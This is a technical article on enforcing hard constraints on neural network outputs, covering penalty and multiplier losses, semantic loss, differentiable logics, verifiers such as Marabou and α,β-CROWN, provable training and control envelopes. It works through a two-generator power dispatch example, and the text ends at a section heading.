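# Guaranteeing that neural network outputs satisfy hard constraints: solvers, constrained decoding and training

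## Structured predictions, hard constraints and what a guarantee is

Structured prediction is the part of machine learning that deals with outputs made of several parts that must fit together. In a route across a map, for example, each step must begin where the last one ended. Other examples are a completed Sudoku grid, a schedule for a group of power stations, and a record in JSON, the bracketed text format that programs use to exchange data. Many of these tasks have hard constraints, which are rules that every output must satisfy. A designer may trade off a preference, such as low cost, against other aims, but a hard constraint must always hold. A route must be unbroken, for instance, because nobody can follow one with a gap in it.

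Ordinary training on examples does not guarantee that any particular output of a neural network will obey a rule. To address this, engineers add terms to the training objective, use special final layers, restrict text generation, or repair the output with a separate program. These methods differ in how much computation they need and how they affect accuracy. They also differ in what their success shows about the network, since a system can satisfy every constraint even if its network has learned none of them.

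### How good parts make a bad whole

A network that labels traffic lights from a car's camera usually computes a number between 0 and 1 for every possible label, and the software reports each label whose number exceeds a threshold, say 0.5. If "red" gets 0.6 and "green" gets 0.55, the software reports that the light is both red and green, because nothing in the design compares the two numbers. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues show a real case from driving video in which a model labelled a light red, then labelled the same light both red and green one frame later.

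Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, call this design a fully independent layer. It treats the probability of a whole output as the product of the probabilities of its parts:

p(y₁, …, y_L | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x) · … · p(y_L | x)

A product of this kind cannot express "one or the other, but not both". If the image is blurred and the light is equally likely to be red or green, the best separate scores are 0.5 and 0.5. The product then assigns probability 0.25 to both colours together and 0.25 to neither, so half of the probability goes to outcomes that never happen, even though each score is correct on its own.

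A network can therefore get most individual labels right and still often produce an invalid output. Ahmed and colleagues trained a small network to find the shortest path through a 4×4 grid with some of its connections missing. It got 85.9% of the individual labels right, but only 7.0% of its outputs were valid paths. They also trained a larger network to mark the cells of the route with the lowest total weight across 12×12 terrain maps from the game Warcraft II. It got 97.7% of the labels right, and 56.9% of its outputs were valid. In *CASPER*, Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026) used the same architecture on the Warcraft task and got valid paths 62.5% of the time on 12×12 maps and 6.4% of the time on 30×30 maps. The architecture is old, so these figures don't measure the field's progress, but they do show that valid outputs become rarer on larger maps, because a longer route has more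 places to break.

The violation rate is the share of outputs that break at least one constraint. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 rules for the 41 labels of a driving dataset. The rules allow 4,985,868 of the roughly 2.2 trillion possible label combinations. Six video models that were state of the art at the time broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions. Changing the threshold for predicting a label did not solve the problem, because a low threshold lets contradictory labels through and a high one removes labels that the rules require, such as at least one agent label (a car, a pedestrian, a traffic light). Better detection did not always mean fewer violations either, as one model detected more accurately than another but had a higher violation rate.

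Numerical outputs can also violate constraints. A person's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than their risk within five. *Machine Learning with Requirements* trained a separate model for each horizon from one to ten years, and the neural networks predicted a lower risk for a longer horizon at least once for over 99% of patients. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did so for about 20%.

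### Two generators and some definitions

The *feasible set*, usually written C(x), holds all outputs that satisfy the constraints for a given input x. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) likewise defines constraints as whatever delimits the outputs that can meaningfully go with each data point. The set can be the same for every input, as with the fixed limits of a motor, or it can change with the input. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) draws this distinction because some methods can handle only fixed sets.

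A small example will serve throughout. Two generators, A and B, must together supply 100 MW. Each can give between 0 and 60 MW. Energy from A costs 10 per MWh and energy from B costs 30. With a and b for the two outputs:

a + b = 100, 0 ≤ a ≤ 60, 0 ≤ b ≤ 60, cost per hour = 10a + 30b

Neither generator can drop below 40 MW, since the other cannot exceed 60 MW. The feasible set is therefore the line segment from (40, 60) to (60, 40), and the cheapest point on it is (60, 40), which costs 1,800 per hour.

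Suppose that a network predicts (45, 60). This is the *raw prediction*, the network's output before any layer, mask or solver changes it. As with the traffic light, each value is acceptable alone, since both lie between 0 and 60, but the combination is not. The values sum to 105, so the schedule misses the balance by 5 MW.

Lowering A by 5 MW gives (40, 60), which satisfies every constraint, so the output is now *valid*. To be *correct*, which is a stronger condition, it would also have to be the cheapest feasible schedule. It is the most expensive one, at 2,200 per hour. Its *optimality gap*, the difference from the best feasible cost, is 400. An operator who applied this repair every hour would have a violation rate of zero but would pay 22% more than necessary for electricity.

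The gap between validity and correctness can also be large in real experiments. Konathala and colleagues added a final layer that goes through the parts of the output in order and picks, for each, the highest-scoring value the rules still allow. Every path it produced was valid, but the share that were also minimum-weight paths was 78.7% on 12×12 maps and 12.1% on 30×30 maps. The 100% validity rate doesn't reflect this difference, although a path that narrowly misses the minimum may still be good.

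### Where the rule enters

Designers can enforce a constraint in four places.

One way to impose a constraint is through the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize. A constraint loss adds a term that grows when the output breaks a rule. This penalty discourages violations, but *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not guarantee the network will satisfy the constraints once in use. In a regression test in *ENFORCE* (2025), a penalty of this kind eliminated violations of the lower bound but left 4% infeasibility at the upper bound.

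A constraint layer at the end of the model maps any raw prediction into the feasible set. Gradients, which training uses to adjust the network's weights, can pass through the layer, so the network and the layer can be trained together.

Language models generate text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and constrained decoding enforces the constraint inside that loop. At each step, it removes every token that would make a valid output impossible. If a JSON field must hold a number, the model cannot begin it with a letter.

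A post-hoc solver is a separate program that repairs, replaces or completes the prediction of a network that was trained without it. Giunchiglia and colleagues noted in *ROAD-R* that this suits a company that has bought a model and cannot access its internals. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *CAffNet* that repair after training may lead to worse solutions than a layer trained with the network.

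The same computation can be a layer or a post-hoc solver, depending on whether the network trained with it in place. Projection, which replaces a prediction with the nearest point of the feasible set, turns (45, 60) into (42.5, 57.5) in either case. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) compares a network trained through the projection with one trained with penalties and projected only at test time. Constraint violation was the same for both, but the average relative shortfall from the best objective value was 0.00216 for the first network and 0.02178 for the second, about ten times as much.

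The generator example shows how this can happen. A raw prediction of (70, 50) violates the constraints more than (45, 60) does, since it overshoots the balance by 20 MW and exceeds A's limit. But its projection is (60, 40), the cheapest feasible schedule. Only training through the projection rewards a network for raw predictions like (70, 50).

### Three kinds of guarantee

People use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength.

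The weakest guarantee is a violation rate measured on a set of test cases. A system that breaks no rule in 1,000 independent tests could still have a true violation rate of about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, and that bound holds only for inputs from the same source as the tests. On inputs from a different source, the rate can be much higher. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) cites SATNet, a 2019 network that solved 98.3% of its Sudoku test puzzles but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer given digits (17 to 34, compared with 31 to 42 in the original set).

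A violation rate measured on raw predictions describes the network alone, but if it is measured on final outputs, it also reflects everything that comes after the network. A claim of "no violations" is close to useless for judging the network unless the reader knows which was measured.

Checking each output gives a firmer guarantee. A program tests the finished output against the rules and withholds it if it fails. For the generators, this takes one addition and a few comparisons. For Sudoku, it takes a pass over the rows, columns and boxes, which is far less work than solving the puzzle. Kong and colleagues stress that accuracy describes a whole distribution of cases, while certification applies to a single output. Even if a model is 99.9% accurate, any given answer may be one of the failures, and checking it against the rules shows whether it is valid.

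This guarantee applies to the whole system, including the network, the checker and whatever happens after a rejection. We can't infer from it how often the network fails. If nine in ten raw predictions break a rule, the system still releases only valid outputs, but it needs a retry, a solver or a human operator to handle those nine. The check also tests only whether an output obeys the rules, not whether it is correct. Kong and colleagues describe a Sudoku system in which a network reads handwritten digits and a solver fills in the rest. The completed grids always obey the rules, given the digits as read, but if the network misreads a digit, the solver may produce a valid solution to the wrong puzzle.

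The strongest claim is a proof for all inputs. Konathala and colleagues define a model as compliant with a set of constraints if its output satisfies them for every input. Such a proof can be about two different things, and the difference matters for the rest of the subject.

A guarantee may be about the trained network itself. A verifier is a program that takes a network with fixed weights and a region of inputs, and tries to prove that a property holds throughout the region. For the generators, the property might be that a + b stays within 1 MW of demand for every demand between 80 and 110 MW. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard terms: a verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it confirms every true property. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside the region, and it no longer applies if the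 network is retrained.

The proof may instead be about the layer. Grontas and colleagues point out that their model's output lies in the chosen set for any choice of weights. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) uses a layer with a similar property, which holds for every input and every parameter value, provided that no constraint is a linear combination of the others. Those parameter values include random weights, so even an untrained network would satisfy the constraints. The proof therefore concerns the system and is not evidence that the network has learned the rule.

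### What every guarantee takes for granted

All three kinds depend on four assumptions: the designer wrote the constraint correctly, the right answer satisfies it, the feasible set is not empty, and the enforcing code is sound.

The feasible set can be empty. If demand rises to 130 MW, two generators of 60 MW cannot meet it, so no layer or solver can find a valid schedule. Grontas and colleagues assume a non-empty set for every input. The theorem of Konathala and colleagues assumes that some output can satisfy all the rules, and their program raises a flag if it finds otherwise while preparing the rules. One test in advance is not enough when the feasible set changes with the input, as it does with demand.

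The soundness of the code depends partly on numerical precision. The projection in *Πnet* runs for a finite number of steps, so its output satisfies the equations but may slightly exceed the other limits. In one demonstration, the constraints held in all 1,000 test cases to within a tolerance of 0.001. Exceeding a 60 MW generator limit by 0.001 MW is harmless, but the claim that the constraints hold must still include the tolerance. Szász and colleagues caution more generally that a proof about a network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed program, which rounds its numbers and may add them in a different order.

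The remaining two assumptions concern the rule, and no enforcement method can check them for the designer. The air mission study describes a layer that gives zero probability to every course of action outside a certified set, and acknowledges that the designers must choose what belongs in the set.

A rule can be too weak to exclude wrong outputs. Suppose the generator schedule arrives as a JSON record, and a schema (a formal description of the fields a record must have) requires three numbers: the output of A, the output of B and the total. A record with 45, 60 and 100 passes even though it misses the balance by 5 MW, because the schema checks that each field is present and has the right type but does not check the sum. The path rule that Konathala and colleagues enforced in the Warcraft experiments describes a walk step by step, and it also admits walks that return to a cell they have already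 visited. The researchers removed these loops before scoring any method. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia and colleagues warn that their 243 rules may not be complete.

A rule can also exclude the right answer, which is arguably worse. If someone enters A's limit as 50 MW by mistake, the cheapest schedule allowed is (50, 50), at 2,000 per hour. The system cannot produce the correct schedule, (60, 40), however well the network has learned, and the violation rate stays at zero, so nothing raises an alarm. Giunchiglia and colleagues left "pedestrians should cross at crossings" out of *ROAD-R* because real pedestrians do not always comply. A detector bound by that rule could not have correctly described the scene in March 2018 when an Uber test car fatally injured a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a street away from any designated crossing.

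They dropped another rule, that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, even though it was true, because some of the human-made labels in the dataset broke it. The team kept only rules that every label satisfied. *Machine Learning with Requirements*, which shares two of its authors with *ROAD-R*, however, calls it odd to train a model on data already known to be wrong. In that paper, Giunchiglia and colleagues advise that when a model behaves unexpectedly, developers should first check whether the requirement was suitable, and only then whether the data were representative.

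## Training the network to obey the constraint, and proving that it does

A constraint loss changes only the training objective, so the trained network runs as fast as before, with no extra layer or solver. But the loss applies only to the training examples, and training may leave small violations even on those. Guaranteeing more requires a proof that the trained network obeys the constraint, which is much harder and limits both the size of the network and the kind of constraint.

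### Why a penalty stops short

Suppose that a network outputs a single number y. The data favour y = 3, but a rule says that y may be at most 2, so the best permitted answer is 2. A squared penalty turns the rule into an extra term in the loss, with a weight w that the designer chooses:

minimise (y − 3)² + w · max(0, y − 2)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives y = 2 + 1/(1 + w). With a weight of 1, y is 2.5, and with a weight of 100, it is about 2.01. No finite weight brings y down to the limit of 2, because the penalty's slope is zero there while the data term still pulls y towards 3.

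Very large weights also make training harder. Gradient descent adjusts y in steps, and it diverges if they are too long for the curvature of the loss. In this example the longest stable step is 1/(1 + w), so a weight of 100 requires steps about 100 times shorter than training with no penalty. Something similar happens in large networks. *Universal Image Restoration via Internalized Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which trains a model to repair damaged images, reports that strong fixed penalties can outweigh the restoration objective and slow its optimisation.

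A penalty proportional to the violation itself, w · max(0, y − 2), gives exactly 2 once the weight w is at least 2. With a smaller weight, the output still exceeds 2, and a weight of 1 also gives 2.5. The weight needed depends on how hard the data pull against the rule, which the designer rarely knows in advance.

### Multipliers that adapt during training

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that the training procedure finds for itself. The procedure alternates between updating the network and updating the multiplier λ, which rises while the output breaks the rule and falls when there is room to spare:

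minimise (y − 3)² + λ(y − 2), then set λ to max(0, λ + η(y − 2))

Here η is a step size. For a given λ, the minimum is at y = 3 − λ/2. If λ starts at 0 and η is 1, y goes from 3 to 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 and so on. The violation halves each time, and λ settles at 2 instead of growing without limit.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that adaptive methods of this kind should replace fixed weights wherever a requirement is non-negotiable. They object to the common practice of adding the constrained quantity itself to the loss, but not to classical penalties on violations, such as the squared one above. In one of their examples, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some limit. Any fixed weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives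 x = 0, which satisfies the limit but has the worst possible objective value. The best permitted answer lies in between, and no fixed weight reaches it. An adaptive multiplier found it at every limit they tried, provided they damped its updates enough.

Their practical objection is that fixed penalty coefficients take repeated training runs to tune. To train a network in which at least half of the weights are zero, a search over coefficients took seven full runs, whereas a constrained method can do it in one. They also argue, it seems rightly, that penalties make designers less accountable. Changing a limit from 2 to 2.1 visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes it in a way that can pass for ordinary tuning.

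Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that none of this guarantees the constraints will hold on new inputs. Some of their constraints also apply to averages, whereas a hard constraint has to hold for each output. One experiment requires the average predicted probability of a class to be at least 70%, which a network can satisfy even if many of its individual predictions fall below 70%.

### Semantic loss

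With yes-or-no labels, there is no obvious way to measure how badly an output breaks a rule. In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) treat each of the network's outputs as the probability that the corresponding label is "yes", independently of the others. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that labels drawn this way satisfy the rule.

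Take the rule "exactly one of three labels is on" and a network that outputs 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Three combinations satisfy the rule:

- only the first label: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504
- only the second: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054
- only the third: 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014

The probabilities of the valid combinations add up to 0.572, so the loss is −ln 0.572, or about 0.559. It reaches zero only when the network assigns a probability of 1 to one valid combination. That combination can still be the wrong answer, and only the ordinary loss on labelled examples pushes the network towards the right one.

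The semantic loss needs no labels, so a network can also use it to learn from unlabelled data. Xu and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with only 100 labelled images, and adding the semantic loss raised its accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. Much of that gain probably came from making the network's predictions more confident, because a simpler loss that only rewards confidence reached 96.3%. When all the labels were available, the semantic loss made almost no difference.

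The semantic loss helped more with complicated structures. On the 4×4 grid paths, it raised the share of valid outputs from 7.0% to 69.9% and the share of completely correct paths from 5.6% to 28.5%. In a second task, predicting how a person would rank four kinds of sushi, the share of valid rankings rose from 2.7% to 55.3%, with 13.6% fully correct. These are large improvements for one extra term in the loss, but 30% of the paths were still invalid, and more than half of the valid ones were wrong. Accuracy on individual labels fell slightly in both tasks.

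Because the semantic loss treats the outputs as coin flips, it also penalizes justified uncertainty in order to encourage valid outputs. The image of the blurred traffic light supports outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, but these give a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The network can reduce the loss to zero only by becoming certain of one colour, which the image does not justify.

Adding up every valid combination is easy for three labels but impractical for long paths, which have too many. Xu and colleagues therefore compile the rule into a circuit of ANDs and ORs in which the inputs of each OR are mutually exclusive and the inputs of each AND share no labels. Multiplying at every AND and adding at every OR then gives the exact probability in time proportional to the circuit's size. But finding a small circuit is hard for some rules, so Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) could use the semantic loss in only one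 of the four tasks in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*.

### Turning logic into arithmetic

Another family of losses avoids counting combinations by translating the rule directly into a formula. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, describe such a system as a language for writing rules together with a translation that turns each rule into a loss. DL2 ("Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics"), which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a widely used example. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) lists its main translations:

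- "x is at most y" becomes max(x − y, 0)
- "P and Q" becomes loss(P) + loss(Q)
- "P or Q" becomes loss(P) × loss(Q)

A loss of zero means the rule holds. For the two generators, the schedule (45, 60) has a loss of 5 because it exceeds the 100 MW demand by 5 MW. The schedule (70, 50) has a loss of 30, of which 20 comes from exceeding the demand and 10 from exceeding generator A's limit.

The product works for "or" because it is zero whenever either factor is, but it can stall training. Suppose that another generator must be either off or running at 20 MW or more. If its output is *a* MW, with *a* between 0 and 20, the loss is *a* × (20 − *a*), which is 36 at 18 MW and 100 at 10 MW. Gradient descent moves the output up towards 20 from 18 MW, and down towards 0 from 2 MW. At 10 MW the slope is zero, so this loss doesn't move the output in either direction, even though the violation is largest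 there.

DL2 has no operation for "not". *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) traces this to DL2's truth scale, which runs from 0 for true up to infinity. To negate a rule, DL2 pushes the "not" inwards until it reaches a comparison, then negates that comparison directly, so "not (x is at most y)" becomes "y is less than x".

These translations are quick to compute and cover numbers as well as labels, but the loss depends on how the designer writes the rule. Writing the same condition twice doubles its DL2 loss, though its meaning is unchanged. The semantic loss is always the same for logically equivalent rules. When Xu and colleagues tried a different arithmetic translation of "exactly one", one way of writing the rule gave a constant value of 1, so the network could learn nothing from it.

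### Satisfying "if P then Q" by never predicting P

A rule of the form "if P then Q" means "not P, or Q", so it is satisfied whenever P is false. One example in the survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues is the rule that anything labelled a shark must also be labelled a fish. A network that never predicts "shark" satisfies this rule perfectly. This is harmless in logic, but it matters in training because gradient descent may make P false more easily than it makes Q true.

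Li and colleagues show this with handwritten digits. They removed the labels from every image of a 6 and gave the network a rule instead: if an image turned upside down looks like a 9, the image is a 6. In principle this is enough to learn what a 6 is. But with DL2, the network satisfied the rule on 91.3% of the test images of sixes without recognising any of them, because it had learned not to classify upside-down 6s as 9s. With the semantic loss, it satisfied the rule on 97.0% of sixes and again recognised none. Overall accuracy with DL2 was 89.3%, about the same as with no rule.

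A simplified version of the loss shows why. Let p be the probability the network gives to "the rotated image is a 9" and q the probability it gives to "this is a 6". The product loss is roughly p × (1 − q). Since the network has seen no labelled sixes, q starts near zero. If p is 0.7, the loss pushes p down with a slope of about 1 and q up with a slope of 0.7. The push on q weakens as p falls. When p reaches zero, the loss and the push on q are both zero, and the network still cannot recognise a 6.

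As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose replacing the product with a weighted sum, τ × loss(not P) + (1 − τ) × loss(Q). Training adjusts τ along with the network, and τ can differ between inputs. If most of the weight for an image goes to Q, the push towards "6" no longer fades as p falls. Training also sets the balance between the rule and the ordinary loss, so nobody has to choose a penalty weight by hand.

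With this method the network reached 98.8% accuracy and recognised 97.7% of the sixes. On a second set of digits in different handwriting, it scored 80.2%, close to the 82.1% of a network trained with every label, while DL2 scored 69.9%. A network that never predicts P still has a loss of zero, so the method doesn't remove the trivial solution. It makes training less likely to end there, though the evidence for this is experimental.

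The gains were smaller in the other three tasks. In one, a network had to predict the shortest distances between points in a graph. The distances had to be symmetric and no longer than any detour. The new method satisfied these conditions 69.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for DL2 and 43.9% for training without them. In another, an image classifier had to assign each picture to a broad category with certainty. The new method satisfied that rule for 81% to 88% of images, depending on the network. On one of the three networks, DL2 satisfied it for only 31.2% of images, compared with 63.0% for training without the rule.

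We therefore learn little from a violation rate on an "if P then Q" rule unless we also know how often the network predicts P when P is true. Checking this would have revealed the problem with the digit networks at once. It would not catch reasoning shortcuts, in which a network satisfies the rules by using wrong intermediate concepts.

### A perfect test score is not a proof

Even if a network satisfies a rule for the right reasons on every test case, it may break the rule on an input outside the test set. Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023), in *DeepSaDe*, checked how often this happens. In one of their tasks, a network that decides on loan applications must refuse anyone with a salary below $5,000 and no credit history. They trained networks with two kinds of constraint loss, one of them the semantic loss, and with both kinds the networks obeyed the rule on 100% of the test cases.

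The researchers then used a verifier called Marabou to search for violations near each applicant in the data. All attributes were scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the search could change each one by up to 0.1. It found violations near 0.2% of the applicants on average, or about one person in a dataset of 492.

The gap was far wider on a second task, in which the networks assigned songs to genres under the rule that any song by the Beatles must count as rock or pop. The networks obeyed the rule on 99.97% of test cases, but Marabou could produce a violation by slightly changing the input for 42% of the songs with networks trained on the semantic loss, and for 29% with those trained on the other loss. These changes were small compared with the typical distance between two songs, 0.89 on the same scale.

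Some of these counterexamples may combine values that no real song or applicant would have, and a network that fails only on those could work well for years. But even these disprove the claim that the network obeys the rule for every input, and the test score did not reveal them.

### How a verifier proves a property

A verifier covers infinitely many inputs at once by calculating with ranges instead of single values. If an input can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, for example, the verifier computes a range for each neuron in the first layer, uses those ranges to bound the next layer, and continues to the output. If every value in the output range satisfies the rule, then the network satisfies it for every input between 0 and 1.

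The ranges are often too wide. Consider a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons. Both neurons are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5), y = h₁ − h₂

The output y equals x up to 0.5 and then stays at 0.5, so it never exceeds 0.5. Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 0.6. The ranges are 0 to 1 for h₁ and 0 to 0.5 for h₂, so the calculated range for y is −0.5 to 1, and the proof fails because the upper bound of 1 exceeds 0.6. The calculation doesn't account for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same x, so it allows h₁ to be 1 while h₂ is 0, which never happens.

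Verifiers combine two ways of tightening these bounds. They split the region into parts and bound each part separately, which is called branch and bound. They also bound each neuron with a linear expression in x instead of a pair of numbers, so that shared dependence on x can cancel. In the example, they would split at x = 0.5. In the lower half, h₂ is always 0 and y is at most 0.5. In the upper half, h₂ is exactly x − 0.5, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both halves satisfy the rule, which completes the proof. With plain ranges, the upper half alone would need five more pieces.

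Larger networks have many ReLUs that might be on or off within the region. Each one can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases. Good bounds let the verifier discard most cases early, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly. A verifier may therefore find a proof, find a counterexample, or run out of time.

The best current tools compete every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked thirteen. α,β-CROWN won both times. It uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds, tightens them by gradient ascent, and splits the problem where they are still too loose. The benchmarks range from small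 networks for aircraft collision avoidance to image classifiers, and the time limits within each benchmark may total at most six hours. Because an unsound verifier is worse than a slow one, the organisers give 10 points for a right answer and take away 150 for a wrong one.

The 2026 organisers also changed how they check counterexamples, because both networks and verifiers round their numbers. Earlier rules tolerated small deviations from the specification, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could find a "counterexample" to it, and both could count as correct. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly.

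### What verifiers can and cannot handle

According to *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025), specialised verifiers can handle networks of up to millions of neurons. General-purpose proof assistants, which are programs for checking proofs step by step, have managed only a few hundred. Difficulty also depends on the size of the region being verified, so a large network over a tiny region can be easier to verify than a small network over a wide one. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

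Verifiers are also limited in the kinds of rules they can check. Most are built for linear inequalities, such as a + b ≤ 101, over a box of inputs. Marabou could not check two of the five tasks in *DeepSaDe*, one about the sum of four predicted digits and the other about rankings. The competition's older format for writing properties could not express some linear rules, or rules that compare two runs of the same network. For example, the rule that a higher income must never reduce someone's chance of a loan compares the network's outputs for two applicants. The format introduced in 2026 covers such cases and nonlinear operations. The tools could handle most properties written in it, and fell back on the older format for those they did not support.

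Some tools can handle larger networks because they don't try to prove that the constraint holds for every input. Kaulen and colleagues describe one such method, in a tool called NNV, that offers only a probabilistic guarantee. This weaker guarantee may be enough for many purposes.

### Training a network that stays provable

A verifier's counterexample does not show how to fix the network, and retraining may remove that counterexample but create others. Two research groups have instead made the proof part of training, with very different trade-offs.

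*DeepSaDe*, a method by Goyal and colleagues, trains a network using both gradient descent and a logic solver. Gradient descent trains all the layers except the last. For the last layer, the program computes the range of values it can receive, given the permitted range of inputs, and looks for weights that satisfy the rule for every value in that range. It first tries a few candidates along the gradient descent direction. If none of them works, the solver searches for weights that satisfy the rule and fit as many training examples as possible. If the rule involves an input, such as salary, a direct connection copies that input to the last layer.

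Each time gradient descent changes the earlier layers, the ranges change and the guarantee no longer holds. The program therefore saves a candidate network before each of these changes, and at the end it keeps the one that does best on validation data. All the final networks satisfied their constraints, and Marabou found no counterexamples in the three tasks it could check. The table compares them with networks trained with a constraint loss or, for the digits, with ordinary training.

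| Task | Measure | Comparison network | DeepSaDe | Training time, comparison | Training time, DeepSaDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household expenses | Squared error (lower is better) | 30.5 | 38.4 | 4 minutes | 28 hours |
| Loans (semantic loss) | Accuracy | 80.2% | 80.0% | 45 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Music genres (semantic loss) | Accuracy | 82.5% | 80.1% | 2 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| Four digits with a sum above 10 | All four correct | 23.9% | 6.6% | 54 minutes | 63 hours |
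| Sushi ranking (semantic loss) | Whole ranking correct | 4.1% | 11.1% | 5 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Obtaining the proof reduced accuracy only slightly for loans but eliminated most of it for the digits. For sushi, by contrast, the researchers could get every test ranking valid with the semantic loss only by weighting it so heavily that the network nearly stopped learning the preferences themselves. Overall, training for the proof took 10 to 500 times longer than training with the other methods. The networks and datasets were small, so the method is far from practical for large models. The paper also suggests setting the permitted range of inputs to the lowest and highest values in the training data, so the proof would not cover an applicant with a higher salary than anyone in that data.

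*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2024) makes the proof almost independent of the network's size. The main network produces a set of internal values. A clipping step then keeps each value between a lower and an upper bound, which are computed by much simpler functions, and a final linear layer turns the clipped values into the output. To check the constraint, the solver needs only the bounds and the final layer.

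Suppose one internal value z is clipped to between 0 and 1, and the output is y = 1.5z + 0.4. Then y is at most 1.9, whatever the main network computes, so the rule "y is at most 2" holds. If a training step changes the final layer to 1.8z + 0.4, y could reach 2.2. The method then makes the smallest correction to the weights that restores the rule, which here gives 1.7z + 0.3. It repeats such corrections throughout training and makes a more thorough attempt at the end.

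The check can reject a network that obeys the rule, because the violation it finds may depend on an internal value that the main network never produces. The final correction can also run out of attempts, and then there is no guarantee. In the experiments it always succeeded, and every network had a guaranteed violation rate of zero. The comparison method that only cleaned up the training data broke the rules on more than half of the test cases in the worst settings. The guarantee came with slightly lower accuracy in most cases and about twice the running time. Repairing each output with a solver instead made prediction up to about 8,000 times slower on the hardest rules.

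The experiments covered only two kinds of rule, linear inequalities and labels that exclude one another. Francobaldi and Lombardi leave rules that compare several inputs, such as fairness requirements, and a full treatment of rounding errors to future work. The proof in *SMLE* is about the learned weights of the final layer, unlike a constraint layer that works for any weights. But it doesn't depend on the main network, which does nearly all of the computation, so it would still hold if someone replaced that network with random numbers.

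### When the network obeys its rule and the car still crashes

Many safety rules concern a physical system that a network controls in a loop. In a car, for example, the network makes a decision, the car moves, the sensors take new readings, and the network decides again. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) points out that a proof about the network's inputs and outputs alone ignores this loop.

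A verifier might prove that a cruise control network obeys the rule "brake fully whenever the gap to the car in front is below 30 metres" for every gap and every speed. But if the car closes in at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to match the speed of the car in front, so it will crash even though it follows the rule. Checking the network would not reveal this problem, because the error is in the rule.

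One response is to simulate the whole loop with ranges instead of single values. Such analyses cover a limited time, often only seconds, but cruise control has to be safe however long the trip lasts. Teuber and colleagues instead start from the physics and prove that a *control envelope*, a set of permitted actions for each situation, prevents collisions forever. For cruise control, the envelope always permits full braking, and it permits other accelerations only if the car could still avoid a collision afterwards. They then derive from the envelope the exact property that the network must have, and a verifier checks that the network always chooses a permitted action. If it does, the proof of safety applies to the network too.

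The derived property usually contains products such as speed squared, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Standard verifiers accept only linear rules, so the researchers built a tool that approximates the curved boundary with straight pieces and then checks the remaining doubtful regions exactly. They used it to prove safety over an unlimited time horizon for some scenarios in an aircraft collision avoidance benchmark. In unsafe scenarios, the tool mapped the regions where the network fails, and engineers could use this map for retraining or for a backup controller.

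Daggitt and colleagues work through a similar example with a car in a crosswind on a road 6 metres wide. They proved in a proof assistant that the car stays on the road if its controller keeps a certain combination of its output and the last two sensor readings within 1.25 of zero. A verifier then had to show that the network does so. The two proofs use different numbers for the same condition. The rule applies when the sensor places the car within 3.25 metres of the centre, but the network receives rescaled readings, so the verifier uses a range of 0.09375 to 0.90625. If someone makes a mistake in the conversion, the car can leave the road even though both proofs are correct. Daggitt and colleagues' tool, Vehicle, generates both versions from one specification to prevent this.

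Both safety proofs also depend on a model of the world. The cruise control example assumes the car in front keeps a constant speed. The crosswind proof assumes that the wind never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step and that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. If the sensor is off by half a metre, the safety proof no longer applies, even though the network still has every property the verifier proved.

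## Output layers for numerical constraints

A constraint layer's guarantee holds for any weights, so retraining the network cannot undo it. The layer adds computation to every prediction, and the amount depends on the constraints. Enforcing a fixed sum takes one line of arithmetic, while enforcing a set of curved limits may take hundreds of steps and still leave a small violation.

### Softmax and sigmoids

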